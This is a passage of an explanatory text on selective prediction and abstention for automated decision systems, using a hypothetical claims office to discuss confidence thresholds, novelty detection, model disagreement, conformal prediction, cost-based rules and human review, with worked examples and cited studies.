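P(label k) = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)),

where K is the number of labels. The system answers if the highest probability is above a threshold and abstains otherwise. To choose the threshold, a developer runs the network on decided cases held back from training and finds the lowest one that keeps the error rate among the answered cases acceptable.

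These probabilities always add up to 1, whether or not the training cases included anything like the new one. Suppose a new kind of claim shares a few features with past successful claims, and the network's scores are 6 for "grant" and 1 for "refuse". Its confidence in "grant" is then 99.3 per cent, which means only that "grant" scored much higher than "refuse".

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no adjustment can fix this, because doubt about which known label applies is different from doubt about whether the case is familiar. One of their examples is a network that was 96.3 per cent accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another. A confidence threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar items also accepted more than 92 per cent of the items from each of two other collections. This makes confidence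 a poor detector of unfamiliar cases, though accepting them isn't always harmful, since a network can be right about them.

Low confidence often marks a familiar case on which the precedents conflict. Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, found this pattern in a program that predicted how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. They examined the 10 per cent of predictions with the widest range of plausible values. Molecules whose closest relatives in the training set had very different values were 1.73 times as common there as in a random selection, but highly unusual molecules were only 1.25 times as common. The two groups overlap, because the relatives of unusual molecules tend to have more varied values. If case records behave the same way, an office that used such a score to refer claims to officials would send them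 mostly claims with conflicting precedents, and only a few more unfamiliar claims than if it chose at random.

When new cases differ from the training cases, declining to judge those with the lowest confidence may not help. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images under increasingly severe changes such as cloud and blur. As the changes grew, declining the 10 per cent of images with the lowest confidence stopped improving accuracy, and it made the most overconfident models less accurate on the rest.

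Asking a language model to state its confidence has the same weakness. In a pilot with 1,000 items, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. When no holding was correct but the model chose one anyway, its stated confidence averaged 91.

### Distance from the training cases

A system can also measure how far a new case lies from the old ones. The developer runs the training cases through the trained network and stores their hidden values. For each new case, the system computes the distance to the nearest stored cases, or the Mahalanobis distance to the average case for each label. It abstains if the distance exceeds, say, 95 per cent of the distances for familiar cases held back from training.

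This can miss a new feature because the network never learned to represent it. Suppose feature 3 records whether a claimant lives on a ship, and nobody in the training file did, so x₃ was always 0. Each hidden value starts from a weighted sum of the features, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and so on. A training step changes w₃ by

−η × δ × x₃,

where η is the size of the step and δ measures how strongly the error depends on the sum. Since x₃ is always 0, the change is always 0 too. Many developers also use a penalty on large weights, which gradually shrinks w₃ to almost nothing. When the first claim from a ship arrives, its hidden values will be almost identical to those of the same claim from someone on land. The distance between the two claims is close to zero, so the new one looks perfectly familiar. Without the penalty, w₃ keeps its random starting value, and the feature moves the claim in a direction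 that has nothing to do with its meaning.

A network can also fail to represent features that were present in training but did not help to separate the labels. For example, it can tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs. Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. A random picture of a dog was further from the training cases than a random picture of a familiar class only 53.7 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

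*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proves a general version of this. If the hidden values of familiar and unfamiliar cases vary almost entirely along the directions that separate the trained labels, and the two groups look alike in those directions, their nearest-neighbour distances have nearly the same distribution. No distance threshold can then separate the two groups. Confidence scores fail under the same conditions.

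Measuring distance can also cause false alarms, because a case can be far from the training cases in ways that don't matter. Li and colleagues improved detection by more than ten points on average by measuring distance only along the most useful directions. But the best directions for one type of unfamiliar picture worked badly for others, so a developer would have to know in advance which type to expect.

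Adding a label for "something else" has the same difficulty. Researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". The network put bottles and cans in that category because they resemble cups, but it often failed to put hamsters and mice there. Larger models trained on more pictures are better at detecting unfamiliar ones, though progress on the hardest comparisons was slow.

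One result is more optimistic, though it concerns predicting mistakes rather than detecting novelty. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) compares how likely a case would be among those the network gets right with how likely it would be among those it gets wrong. Abstention rules based on the ratio of these two likelihoods consistently did better than existing ones under covariate shift. But estimating the ratio well requires evidence about where the network goes wrong, which an office doesn't have for a kind of claim it has never received.

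If an office records a fixed list of features, it can flag the claimant on the ship more simply by checking whether each feature of a new claim appears in the training file. This check doesn't depend on what the network learned. It is less useful for text, because almost every document contains some new phrase, and it can't detect a feature that nobody records.

### Disagreement among models

Several networks trained on the same precedents may disagree about a case that those precedents leave open. In an earlier example, 32 rules fitted two granted claims, but for some new claims half of those rules would grant the claim and half would refuse it. If five networks had each learned one of the 32 rules at random, the chance that all five agreed on such a claim would be 2 × (1/2)^5, or 1 in 16, so disagreement would nearly always show that the precedents didn't settle the claim.

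Real networks share an inductive bias and often much of their training data, so their rules aren't picked at random and they can make the same mistake. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 language models. On average, 87 per cent of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority answer was right for only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, so the problem may grow as models improve.

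More training data can also make disagreement between networks less useful. Li and colleagues point out that similar networks trained on more and more familiar cases converge on the same rule. They then disagree less about unfamiliar cases too, although the added data contains no information about those cases.

Disagreement between models of different types can still be a useful warning. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider gave the same one, and sent the other items to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4 per cent of items, but unnecessary reviews, in which the correct holding had been available, rose from 3.0 to 12.7 per cent. The total review workload would be higher, because the 12.7 per cent excludes reviews of items with no correct holding. In the 9.4 per cent of items that still had wrong citations, both models had chosen the same wrong holding, so comparing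 their answers did not reveal the error.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a network's probabilities into a list of plausible labels and guarantees how often the list will contain the right one. For a guarantee of 90 per cent, an office could proceed as follows:

1. Set aside 99 decided claims that played no part in training, called the calibration cases.
2. Give each one a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to its correct label. A high score means that the network did badly.
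3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff. With n calibration cases and an allowed failure rate α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which here is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
4. For a new claim, list every label whose score would be no higher than the cutoff.
5. Give a judgment if the list has exactly one label, and otherwise pass the claim to an official.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.6, so a label needs a probability of at least 40 per cent to be listed. If the network assigns a claim 80 per cent for "grant" and 20 per cent for "refuse", the list contains only "grant", and the system grants the claim. If it assigns 55 and 45 per cent, the list contains both labels, and the claim goes to an official.

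The guarantee holds because, if the new claim comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90, and so no higher than the cutoff. The guarantee holds even if the network is poor, although the lists are then less informative.

The 90 per cent guarantee applies to all claims together, so the error rate among those the system answers can exceed 10 per cent. Suppose that 60 claims in 100 get a single label and 40 get both. The 40 lists with both labels can't be wrong, so all ten errors the guarantee allows may fall among the 60 answered claims, an error rate of 17 per cent. The 90 per cent is also an average over the sets of calibration cases that the office might have drawn. With only 99 cases, the true rate for a particular set typically differs from 90 per cent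 by about three percentage points.

The guarantee also does not apply to each claim separately. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) reports that applied researchers sometimes assume that it does. If seafarers make 5 per cent of claims, the lists could be wrong for every seafarer and still be right for 90 per cent of claims overall if they were right for about 95 per cent of the others. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that a guarantee for each individual case is impossible without further assumptions about the data.

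The symmetry disappears under distribution shift. Suppose the lists contain the right label for 92 per cent of routine claims and 52 per cent of unusual ones. If 5 per cent of claims are unusual, the lists contain the right label for 90 per cent of all claims. If half are unusual, that share falls to 72 per cent, because high scores are more common than among the calibration cases.

Srivastava and Kassetty isolated this effect by changing only the calibration cases. Their program's ranges were meant to contain the true value for 90 per cent of molecules. For molecules with unfamiliar core structures, the ranges contained it 84.1 per cent of the time when they calibrated the program on familiar structures and 90.4 per cent when they calibrated it on other unfamiliar ones. The shortfall was larger in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026),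 where the lists from five models of kidney disease contained the right answer for only 21 to 25 per cent of patients in a different group, against the same target. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports success rates from 12 to 100 per cent across tasks affected by COVID-19.

The remedy is to collect new calibration cases, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) recommends for each new setting. This takes far fewer cases than retraining, but people must first decide those cases correctly, and the cases can't represent a kind of claim that hasn't arrived yet.

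### Three rules under shift

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared several rules for deciding when a model should decline to answer, using two small language models. The target was an error rate of 10 per cent among answered cases. They tested each model on nine sets of changed cases, such as questions from bank customers and multiple-choice questions with an extra misleading option. Three training runs for each model gave 27 tests.

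| Abstention rule | Smaller model: answer rate | Error rate | Tests above 10% | Larger model: answer rate | Error rate | Tests above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Learned score | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 |
| Conformal prediction | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 |

The learned score comes from a small model trained to predict errors from the highest probability, its lead over the second most likely option, and the number of options. It did best, probably because 60 per cent confidence means something different with two options than with 77. Conformal prediction did poorly, which is unsurprising because its guarantee applies to all cases taken together, not to the answered ones alone. Distance alone predicted errors barely better than chance, because some distant cases were easy and some nearby ones were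 hard.

No rule made the smaller model reliable on the hardest material, the bank questions and a set of financial tweets. Even among the 5 per cent of answers it was most confident about, 30 to 60 per cent were wrong. A low error count can also be meaningless. The researchers' full system stayed within a 5 per cent error target in every test, but only because it declined almost everything.

### When is it worth abstaining?

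The right threshold depends on what mistakes and reviews cost. Suppose a wrong judgment costs ten times as much as a review, and a review costs 1. If the system's confidence p is calibrated, answering has an expected cost of 10(1 − p), so it is cheaper than a review when

10(1 − p) < 1, which means p > 0.9.

The system should therefore answer only when its calibrated confidence exceeds 90 per cent. This is Chow's rule, which *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states for any number of labels. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only has to determine whether the probability is above the threshold, not its exact value.

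A made-up office with 1,000 claims shows how answer rate trades against error.

| System answers when confidence is | Answer rate | Errors | Error rate among answers | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 100% | 90 | 9.0% | 0 | 900 |
| Above 70% | 90% | 50 | 5.6% | 100 | 600 |
| Above 90% | 75% | 20 | 2.7% | 250 | 450 |
| Above 99% | 50% | 5 | 1.0% | 500 | 550 |

The cost is lowest at a threshold of 90 per cent, as expected from the rule. A higher threshold prevents another 15 errors, which saves 150, but the extra reviews cost 250.

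*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares such results with a perfect ordering, in which every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. This network judges 910 claims correctly, so with a perfect ordering the office could answer 91 per cent of all claims without a mistake. Real systems fall short because some outcomes can't be predicted from the record, because the network hasn't learned the best rule, and because it makes some mistakes with high confidence. The paper shows that correcting overstated confidence does little to close the gap. If the office rescales every figure of 99 per cent to 90 and every 90 to 75, the claims stay in the same order, so the office makes the same errors at each answer rate. Rescaling does help the office choose the right row. Without it, a network that reports 95 per cent confidence but is right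 80 per cent of the time would answer claims at an expected cost of 2 each, when a review costs 1.

The rule changes if one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose the penalty is 20 for refusing a valid claim, 5 for granting an invalid one and 1 for sending a claim to an official. The system should then refuse a claim only if the chance that it is valid is below 5 per cent, grant it only if the chance is above 80 per cent, and otherwise send it to an official.

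The confidence threshold also changes if reviewers make mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) notes that what matters is the output of the whole system, including whoever receives the declined cases. If officials misjudge a share e of those cases, the expected loss from a review is 1 + 10e, and the threshold falls to 0.9 − e. If officials are wrong on 15 per cent of difficult claims, the system should answer whenever its confidence exceeds 75 per cent.

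In Demir's results, the benefit of adding a second model depends on how much a wrong citation costs relative to an unnecessary review. If it costs ten times as much, Gemini alone would cost about 187 per 100 items, and requiring pplx-decider's agreement would lower that to about 107. If the two cost the same, the figures are 21 and 22, so the second model brings no benefit. Demir knows of no measurement of the true cost ratio in legal research, and argues that lawyers, not vendors, should choose it.

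The right response to a declined case depends on why the system declined it. If the precedents conflict, an official can weigh them. If a fact is missing, the office can ask the claimant for it. If the case is a new kind, someone with the authority to do so needs to decide how the rule applies, and the office should file the decision as a precedent for that kind.

### Checking the system in use

Officials who review only the cases the network declines will not find its confident mistakes. In the made-up office, 20 wrong answers never reach an official when the threshold is 90 per cent. To find such mistakes, the office needs the safeguard described earlier, in which officials decide a random sample of claims without seeing the network's answers.

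A small sample can reveal a serious change. If the error rate rises from 3.4 to 16 per cent, as in the earlier example of a changed mix of claims, the expected number of mistakes in 200 sampled claims rises from about 7 to 32. But the overall error rate can barely change when the system starts failing on a rare kind of claim. If that kind makes up 1 per cent of claims and its error rate jumps from 5 to 80 per cent, the overall rate rises by only 0.75 percentage points, and a sample of 200 will contain about two such claims.

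Officials should therefore record errors by kind of claim and sample more heavily from the rare kinds. They can still calculate the overall error rate by weighting each kind's rate by its share of all claims. They should note any sampled claim that fits none of the existing kinds, since otherwise a new kind will be recorded under an old one.

Decisions take time, so an office may want alarms that don't need labels. Saeed and colleagues compared the labels a model predicted in each run of 50 cases with their usual frequencies, using

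χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected.

Suppose a network normally grants 60 per cent of claims, so the office expects 30 grants and 20 refusals in 50 claims. If the office sees 18 grants and 32 refusals, χ² is 144/30 + 144/20 = 12. A value that high would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 such runs. In the study, this test detected 95 to 99 per cent of changes in the proportions of labels, which alarms based on confidence or distance missed.

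An alarm doesn't show that anything is wrong, though. The changes in proportions that Saeed and colleagues tested did not lower accuracy. In the COVID-19 study, two standard detectors reported a shift in every task but could not distinguish disastrous shifts from harmless ones. An office may also get no alarm when the law changes but the claims do not, so it still needs newly decided cases.

### The limits of human reviewers

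Reviewers may stop checking flagged claims carefully if most of the flags are false. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 claims are of a new kind, and a detector flags 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. It flags 90 new claims and 495 familiar ones, so only about 15 per cent of the flags are correct.

People also miss errors that they have a professional duty to catch. Demir cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving false AI output. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it doesn't support. The documented cases include judges' own orders. The tracker can't be used to calculate how often people miss errors, because it leaves out the ones they caught.

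The task is difficult partly because wrong answers can look right. Manrique and colleagues scored 11,055 written answers on Colombian law for relevance to the question and for correctness, and found almost no correlation between the two (0.08). A reviewer who checks only whether an answer is relevant will therefore learn very little about whether it is correct.

The way a system presents its uncertainty may help the people who use it. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) cites an experiment in which people were more accurate with lists from conformal prediction than with lists of a fixed length. Such lists could help an official choosing among 30 legal categories, but a list containing both "grant" and "refuse" doesn't help her choose between them. For claims like that, she needs the closest precedents on each side and the facts that distinguish them.

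An office can also estimate how often its officials are wrong on the kinds of case the system declines, by giving them some claims that independent experts have already decided, mixed in with the others and unmarked. It can then use this error rate as e when setting the threshold. The office may also find that its officials need more time for each claim.
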